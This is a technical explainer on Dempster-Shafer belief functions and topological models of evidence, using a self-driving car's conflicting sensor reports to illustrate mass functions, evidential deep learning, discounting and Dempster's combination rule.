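# Dempster-Shafer theory and topological models of evidence: combining uncertain reports in autonomous systems

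## Uncertain reports, belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory is a mathematical theory of how to form beliefs from evidence that may be unreliable or incomplete. Its main difference from probability theory, to which it is related, is that a user can assign a number to a group of possibilities without dividing that number among its members. Engineers use it to merge readings from several sensors, and *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) also lists medicine, defence, finance and climate among its applications. Topological models of evidence are newer and come from philosophical logic. They also represent each piece of evidence as a group of possibilities, but they leave out the numbers, and an agent's beliefs depend only on which pieces of evidence are compatible with each other.

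Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023), in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence*, describe a car that detects an object crossing the road ahead. Its sensors, and the software behind them, produce three reports:

- it is a dynamic (moving) object, with certainty 0.9;
- it is a motorbike, with certainty 0.75;
- it is a pedestrian, with certainty 0.45.

At this distance the car should stop only if the object is a pedestrian or is standing still, since anything else will presumably have cleared the road in time. In the paper, the reports disagree because one classifier was trained only on motorbikes and another only on pedestrians, while the object is a motorbike whose rider wears no helmet, so the sensors pick up human features. The car does not have this information.

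An object also cannot be both a motorbike and a pedestrian, yet the certainties for the two, 0.75 and 0.45, add up to 1.2. Anyone who reads them as probabilities for the type of object has to discard one or scale both down first. Even then, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Pinto Prieto and colleagues imagine two cars with identical sensors. One is fully autonomous and should stop at the slightest evidence of danger. The other only assists a human driver, and it distracts the driver if it raises the alarm too often. The same three reports might justify braking in the first car and no alarm in the second.

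Pinto Prieto (2024), in *Combining Uncertain Evidence*, distinguishes three defects. Evidence is uncertain when its source is not fully sure of it, as with all three reports. It is partial when it leaves some of the relevant questions open. "Motorbike" leaves open whether the thing is moving, and "dynamic" leaves open what it is. Two pieces of evidence are contradictory when they cannot both be true, like "motorbike" and "pedestrian". A report can have one defect without the others. A radar that never errs about movement would give certain but partial evidence, and "dynamic" contradicts neither of the other two reports. Partial evidence also does not favour any one of the possibilities it leaves open. In a trial with several defendants, for example, evidence that clears one of them is not evidence that another is guilty.

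### Putting numbers on sets

The first step is to list the possible states, exactly one of which is true. For the car there are six: static pedestrian, dynamic pedestrian, static motorbike, dynamic motorbike, other static object and other dynamic object. In Dempster-Shafer theory this list is called the frame of discernment. Glenn Shafer, who coined the name, explains in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016) that the list has to be detailed enough to discern what the evidence points to. For example, if a clue suggests an inside job, Sherlock Holmes needs a list that distinguishes insiders from outsiders. If the car's designers had listed only "pedestrian", "motorbike" and "other", they could not have represented the report "dynamic".

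A proposition is any set of possible states, and it is true if the actual state is in the set. "Pedestrian" is the set containing static pedestrian and dynamic pedestrian. "Dynamic object" is the set of the three dynamic states, one for each type of object. The six states give 64 propositions, including the empty set, which is never true, and the set of all six states, which is always true.

A mass function is an assignment of numbers, summing to 1, to sets of possible states. The number on a set measures the support for that set and for nothing more specific. A set with positive mass is a focal set. The report "pedestrian, 0.45" becomes a mass function with two focal sets:

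m(pedestrian) = 0.45
m(all six states) = 0.55

The 0.55 on the whole set is ignorance, mass that supports no hypothesis over any other. Pichon has a helpful way of seeing why it belongs there. An ally sends word that an attack will hit one of two places, out of five possible targets, but there is a 0.1 probability that the communication link is out of order. If the link works, the target is one of the two. If it does not, the message is worthless, and all anyone knows is that the target is one of the five, which they knew already. So the pair of places gets mass 0.9 and the full set of five gets 0.1. A mass, on this reading, is the probability of knowing just that much and no more. In the car's case there is a 0.45 chance that the pedestrian report is trustworthy and a 0.55 chance that it is worthless, and a worthless report of a pedestrian is no reason to think the object is a motorbike.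 (Whether a real classifier's score of 0.45 deserves this reading is a separate matter. Many classifiers produce scores in which the other 0.55 does count against.)

Two further numbers follow from the masses. The belief in a proposition P is the total mass of the nonempty sets contained in P. The plausibility of P is the total mass of the sets that overlap P:

Bel(P) = sum of m(A) over all nonempty A contained in P
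Pl(P) = sum of m(A) over all A that overlap P

Belief adds up the evidence that implies P, and plausibility adds up the evidence that is consistent with P. So long as no mass sits on the empty set, plausibility also equals 1 minus the belief in not-P. For the pedestrian report alone the values are these:

| Proposition | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.45 | 1 |
| Dynamic pedestrian | 0 | 1 |
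| Pedestrian or motorbike | 0.45 | 1 |
| Motorbike | 0 | 0.55 |
| Not a pedestrian | 0 | 0.55 |
| Any of the six states | 1 | 1 |

The plausibility of 1 for "pedestrian" and the belief of 0 in "not a pedestrian" both mean only that this report contains no evidence against a pedestrian. Plausibility drops below 1 when some mass lies wholly outside the proposition. Suppose a better classifier, which could also recognise the absence of a pedestrian, put 0.45 on "pedestrian" and 0.3 on "not a pedestrian" and left 0.25 as ignorance. Belief in "pedestrian" would still be 0.45, but its plausibility would fall to 0.7.

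The second row of the table is where belief departs furthest from ordinary habits. The car believes to degree 0.45 that there is a pedestrian, while its belief in a dynamic pedestrian is 0 and its belief in a static one is 0 too. The parts sum to less than the whole. In general a belief function satisfies

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B)

together with similar inequalities for three or more sets, where a probability would satisfy an exact equation. The gap between the two sides carries information, because it is possible to recover the masses from the beliefs. The mass on "pedestrian" is the belief in the pair minus the beliefs in its two members, 0.45 − 0 − 0 = 0.45, and the same kind of alternating sum works for larger sets. Masses, beliefs and plausibilities are therefore three ways of writing down one state of knowledge.

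The car may drive on if the object is a dynamic motorbike or some other dynamic object that is not a pedestrian. Taken alone, the report "motorbike, 0.75" gives this proposition a belief of 0, since the motorbike might be standing in the road. The report "dynamic, 0.9" also gives it a belief of 0, since the object might be a pedestrian. Neither report alone supports driving on, however high its certainty. Together they single out a dynamic motorbike, which is why so much of the theory concerns combining reports.

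### The contrast with probability

If 0.45 were the probability of a pedestrian, the probability that the object is not a pedestrian would have to be 0.55, because the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1. The 0.55 would have to be divided among the two motorbike states and the two "other" states, and the 0.45 between a static and a dynamic pedestrian. The classifier's output gives no basis for any of these divisions.

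A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by probabilities, would also ask how likely the object was to be a pedestrian before the report came in, and work that into the answer. Smets's *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000) compares the Bayesian and belief-function calculations on a murder case. A witness whose reliability is 0.7 testifies that the killer is male, and beforehand male and female seemed equally likely. The Bayesian adds the 0.7 probability that the witness is reliable to half of the 0.3 probability that he is not, which gives 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 for male. The belief-function calculation gives 0.7 for male and 0 for female. Smets calls the 0.7 the justified component and the extra 0.15 the random component, which would matter only if some random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male.

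For the car, the same Bayesian calculation gives different answers depending on which prior we choose, even though the sensor data are identical. If the six states have equal prior probability, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.45 + 0.55 × 1/3, or about 0.63. If "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" have equal prior probability, it is 0.45 + 0.55 × 1/2, or about 0.73.

This counts much more strongly against arbitrary priors than against good ones. Smets's example is persuasive partly because it is set in a courtroom, where it would be improper to hold a group's crime statistics against one of its members. That concern does not apply to a car maker. If most of the objects that cross at a certain junction are pedestrians, it would be odd to build a car that ignored this. Dempster-Shafer theory allows an engineer to use reliable frequencies, because a mass function whose focal sets each contain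 exactly one state is a probability distribution. The theory can also be used when such frequencies are unavailable.

Smets also has a more abstract argument that total ignorance calls for a belief of 0 in every proposition short of the whole set. Three slips of paper, labelled A, B and C, each have a proposition written on them. A person knows that exactly one of the propositions is true but has no idea what any of them is. By symmetry, the person should have the same belief, α, in each. The person also has no more reason to believe C than "A or B", so the belief in "A or B" should be α as well. But the belief in "A or B" can never be less than the sum of the beliefs in A and B, so α ≥ 2α, and α has to be 0. No probability function can meet both demands, since symmetry would give each slip 1/3 and therefore "A or B" 2/3. A Bayesian will reject the demand for equal belief in C and "A or B",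 because "A or B" has two chances in three of being true and C has only one. The argument will probably persuade only people who already think that ignorance differs from even odds.

Shafer insists that theories which set limits on a true probability are different from Dempster-Shafer theory, so 0.45 and 1 should not be read as limits on the true probability of a pedestrian.

### Origins of the two theories

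Dempster (1967), a statistician at Harvard, derived upper and lower probabilities for cases in which the information links a random outcome to a set of values instead of a single value, and gave a rule for combining sources. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' obituary, *Arthur P. Dempster*, describes the core of the work as adding a third kind of probability, "don't know", to "for" and "against". Shafer took Dempster's course in 1971, and Shafer (1976), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, reinterpreted the lower probabilities as degrees of belief and dropped the idea that they were bounds on Bayesian probabilities. The computer scientist Jeff Barnett named the result Dempster-Shafer theory. Philippe Smets then developed the transferable belief model, which treats belief functions as a theory in their own right and allows mass on the empty set as a measure of conflict.

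*Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2011) started the second line of work. It models an agent's evidence as a family of sets of possible worlds, which may be false and may contradict one another. Baltag, Bezhanishvili, Özgün and Smets rebuilt these models using topology, first in a short 2016 paper, *Justified Belief and the Topology of Evidence*. The full account, *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2022), keeps beliefs consistent even when the evidence is infinite, where the older definition could fail. For a car with a finite list of reports, the two definitions agree. The 2023 paper with the two cars combines this line of work with Dempster's.

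In the topological theory of Baltag and colleagues, a belief needs an argument that no other available evidence contradicts. The car therefore does not believe that there is a pedestrian, because the motorbike report contradicts this, and the result would be the same if that report's certainty were 0.05 instead of 0.75. In Dempster-Shafer theory, such a change would greatly affect the degrees of belief, and a contested proposition can keep some positive degree of belief. Pinto Prieto notes that any proposition believed in the topological theory also has a nonzero degree of belief in Dempster-Shafer theory, but the converse can fail.

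Dempster-Shafer theory and the topological model also treat repeated reports differently. Suppose a second camera reports a pedestrian, again with certainty 0.45. If the cameras are independent, both reports are worthless with probability 0.55 × 0.55, so Dempster-Shafer belief in a pedestrian based on those two reports rises to about 0.70. Shafer found this rule for agreeing witnesses in the work of George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop. In the topological model nothing changes, since "pedestrian" was already among the car's evidence. This loses information if the cameras are independent. But if both cameras run the same software and mistake the same bareheaded riders for pedestrians, the rise to 0.70 is unjustified, and the topological model avoids this error because it doesn't count reports.

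## Turning sensor output into masses

Before the car can combine its three reports, its designers have to decide which states to list and how to convert each sensor's output into a mass function. Dempster-Shafer theory has rules for handling masses but not for choosing them, and later calculations can't correct a bad choice of states or masses.

### Choosing the list of states

The states must not overlap, because exactly one of them is true. Suppose the car's list were "pedestrian", "motorbike" and "moving object". A walking pedestrian would then fit two of them. The theory treats states as mutually exclusive, so combining a report of "pedestrian, 0.45" with one of "moving object, 0.9" would count 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 of the mass as conflict, even though the reports agree. The six states avoid this by pairing each type of object with each state of motion. Borderline cases still need a convention.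 For example, someone pushing a motorbike across the road must be given one type, and "pedestrian" is the cautious choice.

The list must also be fine enough to distinguish whatever the sensors distinguish, as well as whatever the decision depends on. Suppose it had only two states, "object to stop for" and "object that will clear the road", because the car only has to stop or drive on. A motorbike may be standing still or moving, so the report "motorbike" would cover both states and become pure ignorance. So would "dynamic", because the moving thing may be a pedestrian. Combining the two reports would then give only ignorance, whereas on the six-state list they together support a conclusion the car can use.

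Each sensor can use its own shorter list of states. Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, mentions families of compatible frames, which relate coarser lists to finer ones. If a radar has only the states "static" and "dynamic", each corresponds to a set of three states on the car's list, and the mass the radar assigns to it moves unchanged to that set. The drawback of a list that is finer than necessary is that each added state doubles the number of propositions.

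The last condition is that the true state is on the list. Suppose the designers leave out the two "other" states, and the object is a crate that has fallen off a lorry. One classifier gives 0.8 to "not a pedestrian" and a second gives 0.8 to "not a motorbike". Both are right, but on the shortened list "not a pedestrian" is the same set as "motorbike", and "not a motorbike" is the same set as "pedestrian". The product 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 therefore falls on the empty set. If the car discards it and rescales the rest, its belief is 0.44 in a pedestrian and 0.44 in a motorbike. With the "other" states on the list, the 0.64 would go to "other".

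Under the closed-world assumption the list is complete, so mass on the empty set must come from a faulty report. Under the open-world assumption, which Smets adopted, the truth may lie outside the list, and the mass can stay on the empty set as a warning. Pichon treats this mass as a measure of how badly the modelling assumptions fit, but a value of 0.64 could mean either a missing state or a broken classifier. Adding "other" to the list is usually the simpler remedy, but it only helps if some sensor can produce evidence against all the named types.

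### Simple reports

The easiest mass function to build has one focal set besides the whole set, like the one for "pedestrian, 0.45". Pinto Prieto calls these functions simple, and the car's three reports all have this form. The 0.45 is the probability that the classifier is in a condition where its output establishes that the object is a pedestrian.

A source can have more than two conditions, though. In Pichon's example, a spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn and reports with one of three code words. Her side knows that she used one of two codebooks, the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. She sends BANANA, which means that she could not find out in the first codebook and that there will be no attack in the second. So "no attack" gets mass 2/3 and the whole set gets 1/3.

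Engineers can treat a sensor the same way by listing the conditions it may be in and working out what its output would establish in each. Suppose a camera outputs "pedestrian", and its lens is clean with probability 0.6, fogged with probability 0.3 and blocked with probability 0.1. An upright figure seen through a fogged lens might be a rider, so the output establishes only "pedestrian or motorbike" in that case. The masses are 0.6 on "pedestrian", 0.3 on "pedestrian or motorbike" and 0.1 on the whole set.

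### Range sensors and grid cells

Many robots map their surroundings as a grid of cells, each either occupied or free. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface, and the mapping software turns each measurement into a probability p that a given cell is occupied. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, give a conversion from this probability to masses. If p is at least 0.5, then

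m(occupied) = 2p − 1
m(free) = 0
m(occupied or free) = 2(1 − p)

and if p is below 0.5, then "free" gets 1 − 2p and the whole set gets 2p. A cell probability of 0.7 therefore becomes mass 0.4 on "occupied" and 0.6 on ignorance.

The formula follows from two requirements. A single reading should support at most one of the two states, and the pignistic probability, which is used for decisions and splits the ignorance equally between the states, should equal the original p. If x is the mass on "occupied", then x + (1 − x)/2 = p, so x = 2p − 1. Without the first requirement there would be many solutions. For example, masses of 0.5 on "occupied", 0.1 on "free" and 0.4 on ignorance also give 0.7, as do masses of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

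The extra number is useful because it distinguishes two kinds of cell that both have a 0.5 probability of being occupied. A cell hidden behind a parked van has mass 1 on ignorance. A cell that half the readings showed as occupied and half as free might have mass 0.45 on each state and 0.1 on ignorance. Only the first cell needs to be viewed from another angle.

The conversion does have an assumption built in, namely that 0.5 stands for no information. On an open road where only one cell in ten contains anything, a reading that brings a cell up to 0.5 is substantial evidence for an obstacle, and the formula would turn it into total ignorance. If a is the usual frequency of occupied cells, the same derivation with ignorance split in the proportion a to 1 − a gives

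m(occupied) = (p − a) / (1 − a)

for any p above a. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the mass on "occupied" is 0.44. These choices matter in practice: in one experiment by Berlenko and Krinkin, masses that did not match the Bayesian sensor model were enough to reverse a comparison between the two fusion methods.

### Neural classifiers

A typical neural classifier computes one score per class and passes the scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1, so none of the total is left to represent ignorance. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) traces the main alternative, evidential deep learning, to a 2018 paper by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, who drew on Dempster-Shafer theory. The 2018 network replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones. This gives an evidence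 count e_k for each class k, and training penalises counts for the wrong classes.

The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities themselves. Its density at the class probabilities p_1, …, p_K is proportional to

p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1), where α_k = e_k + 1

With no evidence every exponent is zero, and all possible class probabilities are equally likely. As the counts grow, the distribution concentrates around the observed proportions, much as repeated draws from an urn reveal its mixture. If S is the sum of the α_k, the masses are

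m(class k) = e_k / S
m(all classes) = K / S

For counts of 8, 1 and 0, S is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12:

| Class | Count | α | Mass | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 8 | 9 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Motorbike | 1 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Any of the three | | | 0.25 | |

Each expected probability is the class's mass plus a third of the ignorance. On the car's six-state list, the 0.667 goes to the set containing static pedestrian and dynamic pedestrian, because the classifier provides no evidence about movement.

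*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) writes the formula more generally as α_k = e_k + W·a_k, where a_k is the base rate of class k and W is the weight of the prior. Ignorance is then W/S. The 2018 method sets W equal to the number of classes, so a longer list of classes produces more ignorance from the same evidence. With ten classes and the same nine counts, S is 19, ignorance rises from 0.25 to 0.53 and the mass on "pedestrian" falls to 0.42. An earlier proposal that Liu and colleagues cite sets W to 2 whatever the number of classes, which gives an ignorance of 2/11, or 0.18, with either three classes or ten.

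### Does the ignorance mass track missing data?

The ignorance mass should be large when a network has been trained on little relevant data and shrink as the training data grows. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* by training several kinds of evidential network on training sets of increasing size and measuring their uncertainty on held-out images. Accuracy rose with the amount of data, but the uncertainty stayed almost constant.

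Their explanation lies in the training objective. For a large family of these methods, training pushes each α_k towards 1 + q_k/λ, where q_k is the true probability of class k for the given input and λ is the weight of the penalty term, which the designer chooses. The q_k sum to 1, so S tends towards K + 1/λ. With three classes, ignorance tends towards 3/13, or 0.23, if λ is 0.1 and towards 3/103, or 0.03, if λ is 0.01. The size of the training set appears nowhere in this formula. (The 2018 objective also has a fixed target, but without such a simple expression.)

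Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the uncertainty estimates of evidential networks with a direct benchmark. They knew the true probabilities because they generated the data themselves, with two classes and one input variable, and they used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. For the benchmark, they drew 100 fresh training sets and trained an ordinary network on each. The spread among those networks' predictions shows how much a prediction depends on which data happened to be drawn, and an evidential network should produce a similar spread from a single training set.

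Under one of the two common types of objective, networks trained without a penalty term had almost no uncertainty. A penalty with λ = 0.01 increased the uncertainty, but the result was still far from the benchmark, especially for inputs outside the range of the training data. No value of λ tried between 0 and 0.5 closed the gap. This is a small artificial problem, and road scenes are far more complicated, but a method that works should have little trouble with one variable and two classes.

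Yet evidential networks often do well at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Researchers measure this by the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so chance gives 0.5. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the 2018 method scored 0.96 when the familiar inputs were photographs from a ten-class collection and the unfamiliar ones were pictures of house numbers, but only 0.69 when the familiar photographs came from a hundred-class collection. Jürgens and colleagues point out that such tests check only the order of the uncertainties. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses, so their sizes matter too. Two networks might rank the same inputs in the same order, but if one assigns an input an ignorance of 0.25 and the other assigns it 0.03, the beliefs after combination could be very different.

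Some of the good detection scores also come from a mistake in the tests. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that published code for language models trained on multiple-choice questions had scored the familiar questions with four answer options and most of the unfamiliar ones with five. Because ignorance is K/S, the fifth option raised the ignorance of the unfamiliar questions. In one comparison, adding an empty fifth option to only the unfamiliar questions raised the detection score from 0.581 to 0.851, although the model's evidence for the real options was the same. A car that fuses classifiers with different numbers of classes would run into the same problem.

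Deliberate attacks are another weakness. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that ignorance stayed low as attacks on the input images grew stronger, unless training included a penalty on evidence for wrong classes.

Liu and colleagues reply that critics have the wrong kind of uncertainty in mind. In their Bayesian reading, the ignorance mass measures how spread out the class probabilities are for a particular input, and they accept that it does not vanish with unlimited data. In their tests on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of photographs degraded by snow, noise and similar effects, ignorance rose with the severity of the damage, as did two standard measures of that spread. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all three quantities depend mainly on S and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S. Liu and colleagues also give up the interpretation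 that a fusion system needs, in which ignorance is the probability that the output establishes nothing. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a work on search-engine clicks, makes the modest claim that evidential learning is a useful heuristic and gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty.

Other researchers have changed the networks. Shen and colleagues trained many networks on random subsets of the data and then trained one network to imitate their disagreement. That network's uncertainty did fall towards zero as the data grew, but the method requires training all the others first. Yoon and Kim replaced the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible weighted mixture of K Dirichlet distributions, each of which adds extra evidence to a different class. An ordinary Dirichlet with ten counts each for "pedestrian" and "motorbike" expresses fair confidence that the two are equally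 likely. The mixture can also represent a case where the object is either almost certainly a pedestrian or almost certainly a motorbike, with no indication of which. Yoon and Kim report that their model's uncertainty also decreases with more data.

Even so, none of these outputs puts mass on the set "pedestrian or motorbike" itself. Set-valued networks, a more recent approach, do this by having an output for each of several sets of classes. Three classes have only seven nonempty subsets, but a hundred have more than 10^30, so the designers have to choose a small number of them in advance. Mass on a set of two classes would suit the car's helmetless rider, because the image shows both human features and a motorbike. Whether such masses are the right size has to be tested empirically here too.

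### Discounting an unreliable source

An engineer who has a mass function m but does not fully trust its source can discount it. If r is the probability that the source is reliable, the new masses are

m′(A) = r × m(A) for every set A other than the whole set
m′(all states) = r × m(all states) + (1 − r)

A report is reliable with probability r and gives no information with probability 1 − r. We therefore multiply each mass by r and add the remaining 1 − r to the mass on ignorance. For r = 0.8, the report "pedestrian, 0.45" becomes 0.36 on "pedestrian" and 0.64 on ignorance. The classifier's masses of 0.667, 0.083 and 0.25, the last of which is on ignorance, become 0.533, 0.067 and 0.4.

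To estimate r, an engineer needs recordings in which the true states are known. The obvious estimate is the source's accuracy, but this is too high, because an unreliable source is sometimes right by luck. Let f be the fraction of "pedestrian" outputs that were correct, and let b be the fraction that would have been correct if the output had nothing to do with the object. Then f = r + (1 − r)b, and so

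r = (f − b) / (1 − b)

A detector that is right 85 per cent of the time, where half of the objects are pedestrians, has a reliability of 0.7. Smets's murder witness example runs the same calculation in reverse, from a reliability of 0.7 to a probability of 0.85. At a school crossing where 85 per cent of the objects are pedestrians, a detector could reach the same accuracy by always outputting "pedestrian", and its reliability would be 0.

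For a source with graded outputs, the engineer can choose the r that brings the discounted masses closest to the truth. For each recording i and each of the K classes k, let d_ik be the pignistic probability before discounting minus 1/K, and let t_ik be 1 − 1/K for the true class and −1/K for the others. Discounting multiplies every d_ik by r, and the value that minimises the total squared error is

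r = sum of (d_ik × t_ik) / sum of (d_ik)²

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a range sensor gives ten cells a probability of 0.9 of being occupied, and eight of them really are. The formula gives r = 0.75. Before discounting, the masses are 0.8 on "occupied" and 0.2 on ignorance. Afterwards they are 0.6 and 0.4, and splitting the ignorance equally gives 0.8, the observed frequency.

A single r can hide differences in a sensor's reliability across conditions and types of object. A camera's reliability at noon is a poor guide to its reliability in fog, so it makes sense to estimate r separately for different conditions where there is enough data. The pedestrian classifier might be excellent on average and still fail on nearly every rider without a helmet. Discounting it by its average reliability would understate its value for most objects and overstate it for those riders.

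The topological model has no numbers to discount, but its users must make a similar choice about which outputs count as evidence. If every class with a positive count qualifies, the counts 8, 1 and 0 give the car two contradictory pieces of evidence, and it believes only that the object is a pedestrian or a motorbike. If a class needs a mass of at least 0.1, the only evidence is "pedestrian", and the car believes it. Designers don't have to calibrate every number, but the choice of cut-off can matter just as much.

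### Common errors

One frequent mistake is to assign the leftover mass to the complement, so that "pedestrian, 0.45" puts 0.55 on "not a pedestrian". Unless a low score is evidence against a pedestrian, this is an error that grows with each report. With the 0.55 on ignorance, a second, equal and independent report raises the belief in a pedestrian from 0.45 to 0.70, as with the two cameras. With the 0.55 on the complement, Dempster's rule lowers the belief to 0.2025/(0.2025 + 0.3025), or about 0.40, so a second detection makes the car less confident that a pedestrian is there.

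Another error is to assign mass 1 to anything short of the whole set. If the car gives mass 1 to "motorbike", any mass that a later report puts on "pedestrian" falls on the empty set and Dempster's rule discards it, so no later evidence can restore support for "pedestrian". If another source gives mass 1 to "pedestrian", all the mass is in conflict and the rule is undefined. Rounding can also produce a mass of 1, which is one reason to discount even an excellent sensor slightly. Berlenko and Krinkin describe a similar safeguard in Bayesian mapping software, a common limit that keeps the probability that a cell is occupied at or below about 0.99995.

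Softmax scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 form a valid mass function, but it is an ordinary probability distribution and lacks the mass on ignorance that a fusion system needs. When shown a deer, a network that was not trained on deer must still divide the full mass of 1 among pedestrian, motorbike and other. Softmax also depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same output as 12, 11 and 10. It therefore discards any information that the overall level of the scores carried about how familiar the object was. Discounting by a measured reliability moves some mass to ignorance, but it moves the same proportion for every input, so the deer gets no more ignorance than a clearly visible pedestrian with the same scores.

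## Combining reports with Dempster's rule

The car now has three mass functions, one for each report, and needs a single one that takes account of them all. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses, gives each product to the intersection of the sets it came from, and rescales the result. For two mass functions m1 and m2, let

K = sum of m1(A) × m2(B) over all A and B with no state in common

Then, for every nonempty set C,

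m(C) = (sum of m1(A) × m2(B) over all A and B whose intersection is C) / (1 − K)

and the empty set gets 0. K is the conflict, the share of the product mass that falls on the empty set. Dividing by 1 − K makes the other masses sum to 1 again. When K is 1, nothing remains to rescale and the rule gives no answer.

### The car's three reports

The reports "dynamic, 0.9" and "motorbike, 0.75" have two focal sets each, so there are four products:

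| | Motorbike, 0.75 | All six states, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dynamic, 0.9** | Dynamic motorbike, 0.675 | Dynamic, 0.225 |
| **All six states, 0.1** | Motorbike, 0.075 | All six states, 0.025 |

These two reports are compatible, so there is no conflict. Based on either report alone, the belief that the car may drive on is 0. Combining them raises it to 0.675, the mass on "dynamic motorbike".

The third report, "pedestrian, 0.45", splits each of the four masses in two. A share of 0.45 goes to the intersection with "pedestrian", and 0.55 stays where it was. Each of the eight resulting products corresponds to one way in which some of the reports are trustworthy and the others worthless:

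| Trustworthy reports | Intersection | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All six states | 0.01375 | 0.021 |
| Dynamic | Dynamic | 0.12375 | 0.187 |
| Motorbike | Motorbike | 0.04125 | 0.062 |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | 0.01125 | 0.017 |
| Dynamic, motorbike | Dynamic motorbike | 0.37125 | 0.560 |
| Dynamic, pedestrian | Dynamic pedestrian | 0.10125 | 0.153 |
| Motorbike, pedestrian | Empty | 0.03375 | 0 |
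| All three | Empty | 0.30375 | 0 |

The last two rows add up to a conflict of 0.3375, and the rule divides the other products by 0.6625. The masses then give these beliefs and plausibilities:

| Proposition | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 0.900 | 1 |
| Motorbike | 0.623 | 0.830 |
| Pedestrian | 0.170 | 0.377 |
| Some other object | 0 | 0.208 |
| The car may drive on | 0.560 | 0.830 |
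| The car should stop | 0.170 | 0.440 |

(Pinto Prieto and colleagues print 0.88 for "dynamic" and 0.16 for "pedestrian", apparently because they rounded the products before adding them.)

The pedestrian report lowers the belief that the car may drive on from 0.675 to 0.560. The motorbike report has a larger effect on the belief in a pedestrian, lowering it from 0.45 on the pedestrian report alone to 0.170. Part of the wide gap between belief and plausibility in the last row comes from the motorbike report, which leaves open whether the motorbike is moving.

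### Why multiply and rescale?

Shafer justifies the rule in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) with witnesses of known reliability. Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car, and in his experience witnesses like her are reliable 90 per cent of the time. As with the pedestrian report, an unreliable statement is no evidence either way, so he believes to degree 0.9 that a tree fell on his car and to degree 0 that none did.

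Suppose a second witness, Sally, is also 90 per cent reliable, independently of Betty. If Sally agrees with Betty, the belief rises to 0.99, by the same calculation as for two agreeing cameras. If Sally says that no tree fell, they cannot both be reliable. Before they spoke, the probability that both were reliable was 0.81. The remaining combinations are that only Betty is reliable (0.09), only Sally is (0.09) or neither is (0.01), which add up to 0.19. Since one of these three must hold, we divide each probability by 0.19, which gives about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05.

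Each part of Dempster's rule appears in this calculation. The rule multiplies probabilities because the witnesses are independent. It intersects sets because, if two reliable witnesses each narrow the truth down to a set, the truth lies in both sets. The rescaling is ordinary conditional probability, P(X given Y) = P(X and Y)/P(Y), where Y is the event that the witnesses' reports can be true together.

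The same reasoning explains the car's beliefs. Before the reports came in, the motorbike classifier had a 0.75 chance of being trustworthy and the pedestrian classifier a 0.45 chance. Their outputs cannot both be right, which rules out the possibility that both are trustworthy, which had probability 0.3375. The chance that the motorbike classifier is trustworthy falls to 0.4125/0.6625 = 0.623, and the chance for the pedestrian classifier falls to 0.1125/0.6625 = 0.170. These are the beliefs in a motorbike and in a pedestrian. The chance for the movement sensor stays at 0.9 because its report is compatible with both others.

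Sensors with more than two conditions work the same way. The camera's lens, for example, may be clean, fogged or blocked, with masses of 0.6 on "pedestrian", 0.3 on "pedestrian or motorbike" and 0.1 on the whole set. If the other report is "motorbike, 0.75", the two conflict only when the lens is clean and the motorbike report is trustworthy, so the conflict is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The belief in a pedestrian becomes 0.15/0.55 = 0.27 and the belief in a motorbike 0.3/0.55 = 0.55. The chance that the lens is fogged also rises, from 0.3 to 0.55. The conflict is therefore also evidence about the camera, and a car could use it to schedule a cleaning.

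Pichon points out that the rule assumes independent sources, yet in this derivation the sources are dependent after the rescaling, because if the motorbike classifier is trustworthy, the pedestrian classifier certainly isn't. He answers that the independence assumption describes how the sources came to be trustworthy or not, before anyone compared their reports. Comparing the reports shows that the two classifiers can't both be trustworthy, and conditioning on this makes them dependent. Similarly, two dice fall independently, but once we learn that they did not both show a six, we can no longer treat them as independent.

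Dempster's rule needs more care when two sources contradict each other almost completely. The more likely explanation may be that their assumed reliabilities were wrong. The rule also conditions on the sources being consistent, which is then very improbable, so it puts great weight on the small masses that remain. Lotfi Zadeh's well-known objection to the rule concerns such a case, and other rules treat the conflict differently.

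### Order, ignorance and Bayes' rule

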